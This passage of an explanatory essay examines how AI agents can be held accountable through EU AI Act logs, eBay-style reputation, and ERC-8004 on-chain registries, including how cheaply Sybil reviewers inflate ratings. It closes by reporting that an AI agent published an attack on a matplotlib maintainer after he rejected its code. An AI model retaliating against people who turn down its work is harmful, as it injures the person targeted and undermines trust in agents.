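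The logs can also be used to monitor staff. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns deployers that to prove human oversight they need evidence of the named reviewer, that person's authority and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. An organisational chart is not enough. But a log of when each reviewer opened an application and how long she spent on it would also let a head teacher rank her staff by speed. The Act requires employers to tell workers in advance that they will be subject to a high-risk system, but this requirement does not limit what the log records.

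Logging applicants' data creates a conflict between the AI Act and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. The GDPR requires organisations to collect no more personal data than they need and to delete it once they no longer need it, while the AI Act requires them to keep logs that may contain a lot of it. The GDPR largely takes precedence, because the AI Act leaves the GDPR's rules in force and its own six-month minimum for keeping logs applies only where data protection law does not provide otherwise.

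The AI Act and the GDPR should seldom conflict over keeping a log for six months. The GDPR sets no general time limit in days, and it allows organisations to process data when a legal duty requires it. The German data protection blog datenschutz notizen treats the six months as a "legal baseline" for retention schedules. A dispute is more likely over what the log contains. Article 12 covers events relevant to risk and monitoring, so it probably justifies storing the hiring agent's scores and the reasons for them, but it is a much weaker reason to keep a copy of every applicant's letter about their health.

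Restricting access to the log and matching its detail to the risk can reduce the conflict. The company could log a case number instead of a name and leave the list that links the two with the school. It could store an applicant's full text only when the agent's score differs sharply from the reviewer's. The ISO/IEC draft supports this approach, since it bases the choice of which events to log on risk and allows more frequent logging during, for example, a cyberattack. But the GDPR still applies to the log as long as somebody can link the numbers back to names.

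A log can also contain too little personal data to reveal bias. If it omits applicants' ethnic origin, it may be impossible to tell whether the agent disadvantages one group. The Omnibus therefore extends an exception that allows organisations to process such sensitive data to find and correct bias when they cannot do so without it. They must delete the data once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends, whichever comes first.

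### Is six months long enough?

Logs kept for six months would have covered the 54 days that may have passed before OpenAI found the Medicare break-in. But OpenAI's later search went back to November 2025, and a company that deleted all its logs at six months would have lost the runs from roughly the first three months of that period.

How much a longer period helps depends on how quickly people notice the harm. Suppose that the chance of discovery is the same every month:

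| Chance of discovery each month | Found within 6 months | Within 12 months | Within 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a wrong payment, perhaps) | 98% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 47% | 72% | 92% |
| 2% (a subtle bias, perhaps) | 11% | 22% | 38% |

Keeping logs for another six months would be almost useless for wrong payments. For harms with a 10% chance of being discovered each month, it would cover another quarter of the cases. Even if logs were kept for two years, the records of the first people affected by a subtle bias would often be gone before anyone discovered it.

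An ongoing bias is easier to investigate than the table suggests. If the hiring agent has favoured younger applicants for three years, the latest six months of logs may be enough to reveal it, and the company can correct the configuration. But without older logs, the company can't show what happened to someone the agent rejected in the first year, so six months of logs are less useful for compensating the people harmed. The Act also requires the provider to keep the system's technical documentation for ten years, so an investigator may know exactly how the hiring agent was supposed to work but have no log of what it did.

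The authorities could face the same problem. The AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, has five years from an infringement to fine the companies it supervises, mainly those that build a system on their own model. It can order such a company to retain data, but an order in the second year cannot recover logs that the company lawfully deleted in the first.

Six months is only the minimum, and the period must also suit the system's purpose. The CEN draft is stricter where harm is irreversible, requiring the provider to keep logs until people can identify the harm and trace its cause. This is a better rule than a fixed number of months because it depends on how long the harm takes to discover, but the provider has to estimate that time in advance. The draft also counts property damage as harm only if it can injure people or interfere with their fundamental rights, which would exclude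 an unwanted order of forty pallets of paper.

The schedule suggested for the payments agent, which keeps consequential actions for a year and full transcripts for 90 days, would be risky for the hiring agent. The Act refers to logs that the system generates automatically, and a regulator might well count transcripts among them. The company could keep everything for six months, then keep only the scores, reasons and case numbers for as long as applicants can still bring claims. Keeping those records longer would still need a justification under the GDPR.

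## eBay: what a seller's record is worth when names are cheap

The logs that the AI Act requires are for companies, schools and regulators, and a supplier deciding whether to accept an agent's order never sees them. The auction site eBay provides better evidence of what a public record is worth, because its buyers often know nothing else about a seller. Whitewashing was also easy there, because a seller with a bad record could open a new account.

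In the early 2000s, an eBay buyer normally paid before receiving the goods. Afterwards, the buyer and seller could each rate the other +1, 0 or −1 and add a one-line comment. eBay displayed the seller's score on every listing, calculated as the number of users who had rated the seller positively minus the number who had rated the seller negatively. A buyer had to click on the score to see the negative ratings separately. A new account started at zero, and eBay marked it with a sunglasses icon for 30 days.

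Comparing the prices that high-scoring and low-scoring sellers get is a poor way to value a score, because high scorers have usually been selling for longer and may also write better descriptions, answer questions faster and stock better goods. Studies of this kind also disagreed. Livingston found that golf club sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more per sale than new sellers, and that negative ratings made no difference. Lucking-Reiley and co-authors found that positive ratings had no effect on the price of collectible coins, but that going from two negative ratings to three cut it by 11%.

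### One dealer under eight names

Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2006), in *The value of reputation on eBay*, avoided this problem by having one dealer sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, sold vintage postcards from an account with a score above 2,000 and a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and sorted his stock into 200 pairs of similar lots. He sold one lot from each pair, chosen at random, from the established account and the other from a new one.

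The two lots went on sale in different weeks, with the same starting price and information. Swanson varied the layout so buyers would not guess one person ran all the accounts. He gave every buyer the same service.

| | Established account | New accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Lots sold, out of 198 | 124 (63%) | 111 (56%) |
| Pairs in which this side did better | 81 | 58 |

Two pairs were excluded because Swanson had mistakenly given the lots in each pair different starting prices. In the other 59 pairs, neither lot did better than the other, mostly because neither sold.

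Resnick and colleagues estimate that buyers were willing to pay 8.1% more to the established account, or about $1.20 on a typical $15 lot. The 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −1% to 19%, so the true premium could be close to zero or twice the estimate. The estimate rose to about 19% when the researchers adjusted for lots with only one bidder. A lone bidder pays the starting price, which doesn't show how much less the next buyer would have paid.

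Regular customers may explain some or all of the premium. Counting each bidder once per lot, 24% of the bidders on the established account's lots had rated that account before the experiment, compared with 11% of those on the new accounts' lots. These people may have relied on their own experience of Swanson and ignored his score. The experiment is therefore fairly good evidence that an established name earned more, at least for postcards, but weaker evidence that the public score was the reason.

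By the end of the twelve weeks, each new account had collected 5 to 17 positive ratings. Resnick and colleagues found no sign that these ratings narrowed the gap, though the sample was probably too small to reveal a gradual improvement.

### Negative ratings that made no difference

To test the effect of a bad record, the researchers bought lots from three of the new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, complaining that the goods were not as described. Swanson then listed 35 more matched pairs. The accounts with negative ratings sold 14 lots and those without sold 16. In the pairs where the outcomes differed, the accounts with negative ratings did better in 11 and worse in 9.

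Buyers would have had good reason to care about a negative rating. Resnick and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of eBay sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings. Sellers with no earlier negative or neutral ratings received one on 0.71% of sales, while those with exactly one received another on 2.5%. The second figure comes from only seven such ratings in 280 sales, but a difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance.

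The researchers think most buyers saw only the displayed scores, which were similar, and didn't click through to the details. Some buyers may also have found the complaints suspicious, since they were short and came from accounts with no ratings of their own. *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation* (Cabral and Hortacsu, 2004) gives the first explanation some outside support. It found that the percentage of negative ratings affected prices only after eBay began to display it beside the score in 2003. The ratings were already available, but displaying the percentage raised p in the cost test.

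Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse records were more likely to leave eBay, and that sellers received more negative ratings just before they left than their lifetime average. Bad ratings may have driven them out, or they may have decided to leave and then stopped taking care with orders. In the paper's model, some sellers who leave return under a new identity. Ratings can't show how often sellers actually did this, because a new account's history doesn't link to the old one.

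The model also suggests that good sellers gain from building a record through purchases. eBay added together the ratings a user received as a buyer and as a seller, so a series of cheap purchases could make a new seller look experienced.

### Why newcomers have to pay for other people's cheating

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models how free names affect a community in which everyone can see what each name has done. In each round, players meet in random pairs, and each decides whether to cooperate or cheat. Each player earns 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both cheat. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the other loses 1. After every round, some players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive.

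If players can't change their names, they can maintain cooperation with a simple rule, which is to cooperate with everyone except a player who broke the rule in the previous round. A player who cheats gains 1 extra now but loses 2 in the next round, when the partner cheats in return. That deters cheating unless the player is very likely to leave before then.

The rule fails when names are free, because a player can cheat, take a new name and meet a partner who sees only a newcomer. If the others cooperate with newcomers, the cheater can do this every round and earn 2 each time, while honest players earn 1 or less.

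The players could agree to stop cooperating for ever as soon as anyone cheats. In theory this would deter everyone from cheating, but a single vandal, or a player who pressed the wrong key, would end cooperation for everybody. A more robust arrangement is for newcomers to "pay their dues". They cooperate in their first round while established players cheat them, and after that they count as established themselves. This discourages players from changing names, because each new name means another round of being cheated.

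Established players don't have to cheat newcomers every time. If a tenth of the players leave after each round, cheating them about 58% of the time is enough, and average earnings are about 0.95 a round instead of 1. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does much better in a large community where people occasionally make mistakes. Established players must be better off than newcomers, or they would cheat and start again under a new name. Taking from newcomers and giving to established players creates that gap with the smallest loss in total earnings. When an established player cheats a newcomer, the two together earn 1 instead of 2, but the newcomer finishes 3 behind.

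Real communities impose dues in milder forms. Friedman and Resnick describe online card traders who expected the trader without a reputation to send a card first. They also say an eBay seller might post goods to a known buyer at once but wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear. Swanson's new accounts may have paid dues of about 8%, even though their buyers got the same service as everyone else's.

Distrust can do more than financial harm to a community. Friedman and Resnick give the example of an online support group for parents of premature babies, which began checking its members' stories after a months-long deception. The suspicion put off some newcomers.

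### How large a temptation a record can deter

We can calculate how much cheating a record can prevent when a cheat can start again under a new name. Suppose an established seller earns h in each period. A newcomer earns n in each of the first k periods and h after that, and a new name costs c. The discount factor d, between 0 and 1, is how much a pound in the next period is worth to the seller today. It is lower for a seller who may soon stop trading. The seller can gain g once by taking a payment and sending nothing, but nobody will deal with the old name again.

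An honest seller earns h in every later period, which is worth dh/(1 − d) today. A cheat who returns under a new name pays c, earns n for k periods and then earns h again. In today's money, that is worth

d[n(1 − d<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − d) + d<sup>k</sup>h/(1 − d) − c]

The difference between the two amounts is what the seller loses by cheating. The record therefore deters cheating only if

g ≤ d[c + (h − n)(1 − d<sup>k</sup>)/(1 − d)]

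With d = 0.95, h = 10, n = 4 and free names (c = 0), the limits are:

| How long a newcomer earns less (k) | Largest gain that the record deters |
|---|---|
| 10 periods | 45.7 |
| 2 periods | 11.1 |
| 0 periods | 0 |

When buyers treat newcomers as well as anyone else (k = 0), starting again under a new name costs nothing, so even a terrible record is no deterrent. When buyers distrust newcomers for ten periods, the record deters a fairly large fraud, but every honest newcomer earns 6 less per period during that time, a loss of about 48.2 in today's money. A seller who cheats and starts again takes the same loss one period later, so the deterrent is about 45.7 after discounting by 0.95. As long as names are free, a market can't strengthen the deterrent without increasing the loss to honest newcomers.

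These limits are probably too generous. They assume that every fraud is recorded, but only about half of eBay's buyers left ratings. If only half of the frauds were recorded, the limit for ten periods would fall to about 22.9. They also assume that a bad rating makes the old name worthless. If buyers ignore the rating, as Swanson's buyers seem to have done, the seller loses nothing and doesn't need a new name.

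The eBay premium gives a rough idea of how much cheating a seller's record could deter. A dealer who took $15 for some postcards and kept them to sell again would gain about $15. If starting again under a new name meant earning $1.20 less on each sale, it would take about 13 sales to cancel that gain, ignoring discounting. It seems possible that the lower price would last that long, since the new accounts showed no sign of catching up. But if the same dealer advertised a rare $150 album and never sent it, it would take 125 sales. Resnick and colleagues don't claim that the premium was large enough to keep sellers honest, because they had no figures for what a seller could earn by cheating.

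### Entry fees and names that nobody can replace

A market can also raise c, the price of a new name. At a price of 20, the record would deter a seller from cheating for a gain of up to 19, even if buyers treated newcomers as well as anyone else. Friedman and Resnick find that a well-chosen entry fee can make full cooperation possible, but only if players have similar means and stand to gain similar amounts.

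They show the difficulty with a community in which rich players care about money only a hundredth as much as poor ones do. If players stay for ten rounds on average, a lifetime of cooperation is worth 10. Cheating once gains 1, so the fee must exceed 100 to outweigh that gain for a rich player. A poor player would never pay 100 for something worth 10. Sharing the fees among the players would return some of the money, but people who expected to stay only briefly would still lose, and others might stay just to collect their share.

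Friedman and Resnick prefer *once-in-a-lifetime identifiers*. An intermediary gives each person at most one such name for a particular setting, such as all of eBay's auctions, and doesn't need to know which name belongs to whom. In their illustration, the applicant writes the chosen name on a letter, seals it in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper and signs the outside. The intermediary checks that this person has not had a name before and signs the envelope too. The carbon paper copies the second signature onto the letter, which the applicant can then take out and use as proof. Cryptographic software can do this with long numbers. An intermediary might still guess who owns a name from when it first appears, and a determined cheat might borrow a friend's identity.

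If nobody can replace a name, buyers can permanently refuse to deal with a cheat. In the example, the cheat would lose 0.95 × 10/0.05 = 190, about four times the limit with free names and ten periods of distrust. Newcomers could also earn the full 10 from the first day, because buyers would know that they were not cheats who had changed their names. For AI agents, such a name would have to belong to the owner, because an owner can create any number of instances.

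The drawback is a loss of privacy, which grows as one name covers more of what a person does. A single name for the whole internet would make people very accountable, but it would also link what someone wrote in an Alcoholics Anonymous group to everything else they did online.

### Deterring the seller and informing the buyer

A record can deter the person it describes and inform everyone else. These functions are easy to confuse because a score like eBay's serves both. If a seller's eyesight is too poor to spot creases in old postcards, for example, fear of bad ratings won't improve the descriptions, but the ratings still help buyers avoid the seller or offer less.

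If sellers can change names freely and buyers treat newcomers as well as anyone else, bad ratings deter no one. Buyers also lose most of the warnings about bad sellers, because the old ratings are still accurate but can't be connected to the new names. They keep most of the recommendations, since few sellers would give up a name that earns them more.

Buyers can recover some of the lost information by noticing that a name has no record, but only in some markets. Imagine 1,000 sellers, of whom 100 are dishonest. In an established market, 90% of the honest sellers have a record, and in a new market only 10% do. If names are free, every dishonest seller drops the old name after cheating. If nobody can replace a name, 90 of the 100 dishonest sellers keep a bad record.

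| Market | Honest sellers with no record | Dishonest sellers with no record | Chance that a seller with no record is dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, free names | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| New, free names | 810 | 100 | 11% |
| Established, names that nobody can replace | 90 | 10 | 10% |

A missing record is a serious warning only when names are free and most honest sellers have a record. In the other two markets, a buyer learns almost nothing from it, since 10% of all sellers are dishonest anyway. As long as few AI agents have a public history, a supplier should not infer much from the lack of one.

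The same reasoning applies to once-in-a-lifetime identifiers. In Friedman and Resnick's model, anyone who could have such a name but trades without it appears to be keeping the option to disappear, so the other players refuse to cooperate. In practice, some people would go without one for privacy, so the inference would be weaker.

### How an agent differs from a seller

Swanson was the same person under all eight names, and he received the money whichever name he used. The deterrence condition depends on both facts. An instance of an AI agent may not last long enough to lose anything, and it may not care about earnings that go to someone else.

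When the administrator deleted the school's purchasing agent, that instance had no next period. Its d was in effect zero, so the limit was also zero, however badly suppliers treated newcomers. Even an instance that ran for years could be indifferent to its record. Its training or instructions might lead it to protect its reputation, but the deterrent would then depend on how the agent was configured, and a developer could remove that deterrent by changing a sentence.

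The agent ordered the forty pallets because it misread a form. It had no temptation to order them either, since it gained nothing from doing so. No penalty on the agent would have prevented the mistake. A record of the order could still be useful, because suppliers who saw it might ask for confirmation of large orders.

The software company is much more like an eBay seller, since it outlives its agents and loses money if customers leave. Its own record can therefore give it a reason to test and supervise them. For the company, c is the cost of starting again under a new business name, which is usually much higher than the cost of a new instance. But the prospect of a bad record can only influence what the company controls.

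A dishonest eBay seller who opens a new account is still the same person, so the old ratings would be just as useful if buyers could find them. An agent's old logs, however, become a weaker guide to its behaviour with each change to its model or instructions, even if the software company has kept them all.

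## ERC-8004: reputation for AI agents that can be abandoned

ERC-8004 is a proposed standard that gives AI agents public records similar to those of eBay sellers. It runs on Ethereum and similar blockchains, which are public ledgers that many computers maintain and no single company controls. Anyone can register an agent, and almost anyone can rate it. The standard went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026, so there is now some evidence of how useful such a record is when a new name costs almost nothing.

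Suppose the school's purchasing agent needs a catalogue translated and finds a translation agent that nobody at the school has heard of. ERC-8004 offers three registries to help the purchasing agent decide whether to pay. The *identity registry* gives the translation agent a number and a token, which is an entry on the ledger that belongs to whoever holds a matching secret key. The entry can link to a file that describes the agent and lists its services. The *reputation registry* holds ratings, each of which is a number with up to two labels of the reviewer's choice, such as "uptime". A rating can link to further evidence, such as proof of payment. The reviewer can withdraw a rating later, but the ledger will still show it.

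The *validation registry* is for independent checks of an agent's work, for example by someone who repeats the task and puts up money as a guarantee. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) found no live version on the three blockchains it studied up to May 2026. The school's agent would therefore have had only names and ratings to judge by.

### A lasting number without a known owner

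An entry on the ledger can outlast every instance of the agent. It shows that the agent's controller holds a certain key, but not who the controller is, and one person can create any number of keys. *Tempting the Agent* distinguishes the identity that a protocol records from an economic identity, which can be traced to somebody who would bear the consequences of misconduct. On the ledger, ERC-8004 provides only the recorded identity.

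The number can also change hands. If the translation agent's owner sells the token, the registry clears the old payment address but the ratings stay with the number, so the buyer gets a good record that somebody else earned. Platforms also register agents in bulk for other people. An account associated with one platform, Nookplot, received 6,975 newly registered tokens and passed 6,909 of them on to other addresses, so the first address to hold a token may not belong to whoever runs the agent.

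The number also doesn't tie the record to a configuration. The owner can replace the model, rewrite the instructions and link the entry to a new description without losing any ratings. An ERC-8004 record is therefore attached to a name, which may stay the same while the instance, configuration, model and owner behind it all change.

### Many names, few working agents

The survey *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, with data updated in 2026) reports 530,266 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) puts the total above 550,000 by October.

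Most of these names probably have no working agent. Xiong and colleagues examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May. More than half of those on Ethereum had no link to a description. Only 3% of the agents on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid description that listed at least one service, about 12,000 agents in total. One transaction on Ethereum registered 182 agents. An owner who may want to abandon a name later can easily register spares in advance, so the age of a registration isn't evidence of experience.

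The same three blockchains held about 155,000 ratings of some 34,000 agents, all from fewer than 3,800 addresses. On BNB Smart Chain, 29,444 ratings came from 76 addresses, an average of 387 per address.

### How the study identified suspect reviewers

In a *Sybil attack*, one party uses many identities to distort a system that counts them as separate. ERC-8004 forbids an agent's registered owner or operator from rating it, but the ban covers only their registered addresses. The owner can create another address, send it a little money for fees and rate the agent from there.

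A new address normally needs some of the blockchain's own currency to pay fees, so Xiong and colleagues traced who had first funded each reviewer, who had first funded that funder, and so on. If address A first funded B, and B first funded C, they put B and C in the same group. They left out funders that were smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain, because many unrelated people may use the same program. They also joined groups across blockchains when the same funder appeared on more than one. Then they removed all ratings from suspect reviewers and checked what remained.

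| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers under suspicion | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Share of ratings they wrote | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents left with no rating | 247 (15.8%) | 3,356 (77.9%) | 24,822 (86.8%) |
| Median cost of one false rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

On the three blockchains together, more than four in five rated agents lost all their ratings.

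Shared funding is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that one person controls the addresses. If a cryptocurrency exchange pays its customers from one ordinary address, this method could group people who have never met. It could also miss a careful cheat who funds each address from a different source. In the largest groups, the reviewers also worked through long lists of agents and reused the same scores and labels, which is further evidence of coordination.

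This looks automated, but the aim was not always to raise scores. Among agents that still had ratings after the suspect ones were removed, the median agent's score fell by 11 points on Ethereum and rose by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the addresses may belong to automated testing services. These services could rate agents honestly and still mislead a buyer who counted each address as a separate customer.

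Few ratings come with any evidence that the reviewer used the agent. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of them included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so Xiong and colleagues also looked for payments of the type used by x402, a protocol that lets software pay for web services automatically. On Base, 94% of reviewers had made no such payment to anyone during the study.

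### What a false rating can do

A reviewer pays only the blockchain's fee, and a single rating can have a large effect. ERC-8004's summary function returns a plain average, and the registry accepts almost any number. If an agent has n ratings with an average of m, one more rating of

(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. The agent with the most ratings had 1,552 of them, with an average of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have brought that to zero.

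Limiting each rating to between 0 and 100 would prevent this, but an attacker could still submit several ratings of 100. Raising the average of n ratings from m to t would take n(t − m)/(100 − t) of them, rounded up. An agent with four ratings averaging 80 would need four more to reach 90, at a cost of about one cent on Base. With 400 ratings it would need 400 more, costing $1.08. The median agent in the study needed only one extra rating. Using the median rating instead of the average would help somewhat, because the attacker would have to supply about half of all the ratings, but this would seldom be expensive at a quarter of a cent each.

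Honest ratings are also hard to combine. Some reviewers entered a score out of 100, some a score out of 5, and others an agent's revenue in dollars. Even among ratings labelled "review", Xiong and colleagues found a median of 4 and a maximum of 100. They recommend a public list that fixes the unit and range for each label.

Xiong and colleagues compare the cost of a false rating with the payments that agents on Base had received, for which the median was $0.70, or about 259 times the cost. This shows that cheating would be affordable, but not that anyone lost money because of it. They did not study whether buyers relied on the scores, and they could trace payments only to agents that did not share a payment address.

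ERC-8004's designers anticipated some of this. In the specification, they warned against averaging everyone's ratings and left each buyer to choose which reviewers to count. But the school's agent knows none of the reviewers, and the services that were supposed to rate the reviewers had not appeared by the time of the study. In the cost test, C is tiny for a record like this, but that doesn't make the record useful. If the school's agent ignores the score, p is zero, and if it trusts the score, L may be negative because the cheat may have written the ratings.

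### Why a better reputation can make cheating more attractive

Even accurate ratings would not keep every agent honest. *Tempting the Agent* models an agent that has earned its reputation and can still take its customers' money and disappear. The agent's reputation has a *level* (how good its ratings are) and a *maturity* (how much evidence supports them), both ranging from 0 to 1. Together they determine v, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent in each period.

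In the paper's simulations, the volume of business an agent attracts, v, is the square root of the product of its level and maturity. An agent with a level of 0.81 attracts a volume of 0.18 if its maturity is 0.04. If its maturity is 0.64, it attracts 0.72, four times as much business for the same score.

An honest agent earns a fee f on each unit of v and chooses how much to spend on quality, which improves its later ratings. An agent that betrays its customers takes a share θ of v immediately, then pays a cost κ to get back into business and continues from a worse position. The discount factor β has the same role as d in the eBay calculation, so it is lower for someone who may soon stop trading. The decision-maker in this model is best understood as the owner, or whoever receives the money and can start another agent.

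A better reputation increases v, which affects both choices. An honest agent can expect more in fees, so it would lose more by cheating. The agent also controls more of other people's money today. A translation agent that takes one $50 job at a time has little to steal, but one that twenty publishers have paid in advance has much more.

### What a cheat gets to keep

After a betrayal, the agent may keep its name with a lower score, or it may have to start again with almost nothing. For an agent with a good record, the first outcome is a weaker deterrent because much of the record's value survives. If continuing under the damaged name is worth W<sub>old</sub> and starting again is worth W<sub>new</sub>, then keeping the name makes betrayal more attractive by

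β(W<sub>old</sub> − W<sub>new</sub>)

With β = 0.95 and values of 10 and 2, this is 7.6. A simple average can leave much of an agent's reputation intact after it cheats. If an agent with 200 ratings averaging 95 cheats one customer and receives a 0, its average falls only to about 94.5.

*Tempting the Agent* qualifies this result. The calculation assumes that each level of reputation is worth the same under both rules, but in a real market, letting cheats keep their records would change those values. The calculation alone therefore doesn't prove that a full reset would deter more once everyone had adjusted. It also applies only when the damaged record is still at least as good as a new one. In simulations that let the values adjust, a forced reset generally left fewer situations in which betrayal was profitable, so the conclusion is probably right under the simulated conditions, though the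 paper has no general proof.

A full reset would be difficult to enforce. Nobody can make a cheat abandon a name, but buyers could agree that one proven fraud cancels all earlier ratings. They would need a high standard of proof, since otherwise a competitor could destroy an honest agent's record for a quarter of a cent. As long as names are cheap, a full reset is the harshest penalty that ratings can impose. Anything harsher would need something like the irreplaceable names that Friedman and Resnick proposed.

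### When betrayal pays

*Tempting the Agent* gives an exact answer for a limiting case in which reputation barely changes and the agent has put up no deposit. Spending on quality would then be pointless because it could not improve the ratings, and an honest agent's v stays the same indefinitely. Honesty is worth

fv/(1 − β)

and betrayal is worth

θv − κ + βV(reset)

where V(reset) is the value of starting again. As an invented example, let f = 0.02, β = 0.95, θ = 0.5 and V(reset) = 2.

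| Volume entrusted (v) | Value of honesty | Value of betrayal if κ = 5 | Value of betrayal if κ = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 | 6.9 | −3.1 |
| 100 | 40 | 46.9 | 36.9 |
| 200 | 80 | 96.9 | 86.9 |

When the restart cost κ is 5, an agent entrusted with 20 stays honest, but an agent entrusted with 100 betrays its customers even though its honest business is worth five times as much. Raising κ to 15 keeps the second agent honest, but not an agent entrusted with 200. Betrayal is worth more than honesty above a volume of 31 when κ is 5, and above 131 when κ is 15. Each extra unit of volume adds 0.5 to the value of betrayal and only 0.4 to the value of honesty, so in this example any fixed restart cost fails to deter betrayal once the volume is large enough.

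Those two numbers are θ and f/(1 − β). If the fee rose from 0.02 to 0.03, each unit would add 0.6 to the value of honesty, and the agents with the best reputations would become the safest. If the horizon shortened to β = 0.9, each unit would add only 0.2, and even the agent entrusted with 20 would do better by cheating. A long and excellent record therefore gives little reassurance if the owner may soon close the business.

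Real ratings change, so the formula is only an approximation. In the paper's simulations, it almost matches the full solution when each period's feedback makes up 0.1% of the reputation score. The match gets worse as that share rises towards 20%, so the formula is a poor guide to a new agent whose score changes with every customer.

A restart cost of 15 would also be hard to impose, because charging it as an entry fee would keep out honest newcomers, who expect to earn only 2. The cost should fall only on cheats. A verified owner would face such a cost if customers could sue, but an anonymous owner would have to put up money in advance.

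### Deposits that a cheat would lose

Under a deposit scheme, an agent locks up money in proportion to the business it handles and loses it if it misbehaves. Let s be the deposit as a share of v, and let a be the cost of locking up one unit of money for one period. In the limiting case, honesty is worth (f − as)v/(1 − β), and betrayal is worth (θ − s)v − κ + βV(reset).

If a is 0.01, κ is 5 and the agent entrusted with 100 has to deposit 10, the value of betrayal falls from 46.9 to about 36.8, while the value of honesty falls from 40 to 38, so the agent stays honest. With a deposit of 12.5% of the volume, an agent of any size would stay honest, because each extra unit of volume would add 0.375 to the value of both betrayal and honesty. Unlike a fixed restart cost, such a deposit rises with the gain from betrayal.

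A deposit also works when nobody knows who owns the agent, since the money is already locked up. It can even restrain an agent that will soon disappear, but it would have to be much larger because the agent has no future earnings to lose. In this example, the deposit would need to be about 48% of the volume.

In the first example, the deposit reduces the value of an honest business by 5%. A deposit may also lower the quality of an honest agent's work. *Tempting the Agent* finds that if the agent is assumed to always stay honest, a larger deposit never increases its effort and may reduce it. The agent has to lock up more money as its business grows, so it gains less from the customers that better ratings would bring. The paper therefore recommends the smallest deposit that prevents betrayal, and suggests paying interest on it or using assets that have few other uses.

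If locking up money is expensive enough, a larger deposit can make betrayal relatively more attractive. Each extra unit of deposit reduces the gain from betrayal by 1, but it costs an honest agent a in every period, or a/(1 − β) in total. When a exceeds 1 − β, the deposit costs an honest agent more than it costs a cheat. In the limiting case, a larger deposit never makes an honest agent switch to betrayal as long as the agent's fees more than cover the cost of the deposit. The paper leaves open what happens when the deposit is so large that the fees don't.

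Somebody must also decide whether misconduct took place. ERC-8183, a related proposal, handles a similar problem for payments by putting the customer's money in a locked account until an evaluator releases it to the agent or refunds it. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) points out that an evaluator's minimum fee can be around $1, while a typical x402 payment is about one cent, and that a deposit works only if both sides agree to it before they trade. That seems reasonable for large orders, where the fee matters less, but a buyer making a one-cent purchase would probably do better to accept the occasional loss.

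### Ratings built from payments

Xiong and colleagues recommend that every rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify. This rule would exclude nearly all current ratings, but cheats could still pay themselves. If the translation agent's owner sends $100 from one of its addresses to another, the transfer looks like a customer's payment on the ledger, and the owner loses only the transaction fee.

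Ramji and colleagues at Circle, which issues the digital currency used in most x402 payments, propose a way round this. Their system, Anduin, uses spending instead of reviews. It finds other customers of the providers a buyer already pays, and looks at where else those customers spend money.

Suppose the school has paid a proofreading service $10. Another customer has paid the same service $4 and the translation agent $6. That customer's support for the translation agent counts for $4, the smallest of the three amounts. A cheat can invent a customer and have it "pay" the translation agent $1,000, but this adds no support unless the invented customer also pays the proofreading service, and the cheat can't get that money back. In the strictest version of the system, total support can't exceed the $10 the school has spent, however many customers the cheat invents.

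Ramji and colleagues tested three versions on 66 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, from March to August 2026. They hid the later payments and checked whether each version could predict which new provider a buyer would choose next. The best version ranked the right provider first for 23.6% of buyers, compared with 3.7% for a ranking by number of customers. In simulated attacks involving 813 buyers, manipulating this version's ratings cost 20% of what those buyers had spent. Manipulating a standard method that recommends whatever similar buyers use cost 0.9%.

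These results are much better than what the ERC-8004 ratings offer, and they require no new records because the blockchain already stores the payments. But the test measured whether buyers chose a provider, and a popular provider can still do poor work. A school that has never paid anyone on the network would get no recommendations, and a good new provider would not be recommended until it had attracted the right customers. Honest newcomers would again be at a disadvantage, because buyers distrust new names when names are easy to create.

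Anduin also assumes that the providers a buyer already pays are honest. The agent in *Tempting the Agent* violates that assumption by building a real reputation before it cheats. If the proofreading service took the school's money and disappeared, the school would have had no warning from the payment record. The service could return under a new address, but it would have to win real customers again before Anduin recommended it, which raises κ somewhat.

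A payment history is also tied to an address, which several agents may share. Xiong and colleagues found 669 ratings on Base that cited an x402 payment, and in 668 of them the money had gone to one shared holding account. Such payments would be hard to link to a particular ERC-8004 number. Anduin's ratings are therefore best suited to providers that receive payments directly at their own address.

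The size of the next purchase matters too. The average buyer in the data had spent about $37, and a fifth of that is roughly $7. Spending $7 to win an order makes sense if the order is worth $500, but not if it is worth one cent. Zhang, Luo and Kate's proposed system, AgentValve, limits the loss directly. Trust starts from a few participants assumed to be honest, and it grows when buyers give good feedback on payments they have made. A payment goes through only if enough unused trust connects the buyer to the seller. If honest participants have extended trust worth $20 in total to a group of cheats, the cheats can take at most $20 at any one time, even if they create thousands of identities. In their tests, the limit held against 10,000 fake identities. Approving a common payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21, which is trivial for a $500 order but at least four times the value of a typical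 x402 payment.

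## An unidentified agent and a matplotlib maintainer: linking a record to an owner

Deposits and payment limits can protect a buyer who deals with an agent of unknown ownership, but not someone the agent harms outside a transaction, such as Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the widely used Python charting library matplotlib. In February 2026, an AI agent published an attack on him after he turned down its code. Anyone could read a detailed history of the agent's work, but nothing in it identified the agent's owner.

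### The rejected code and the attack

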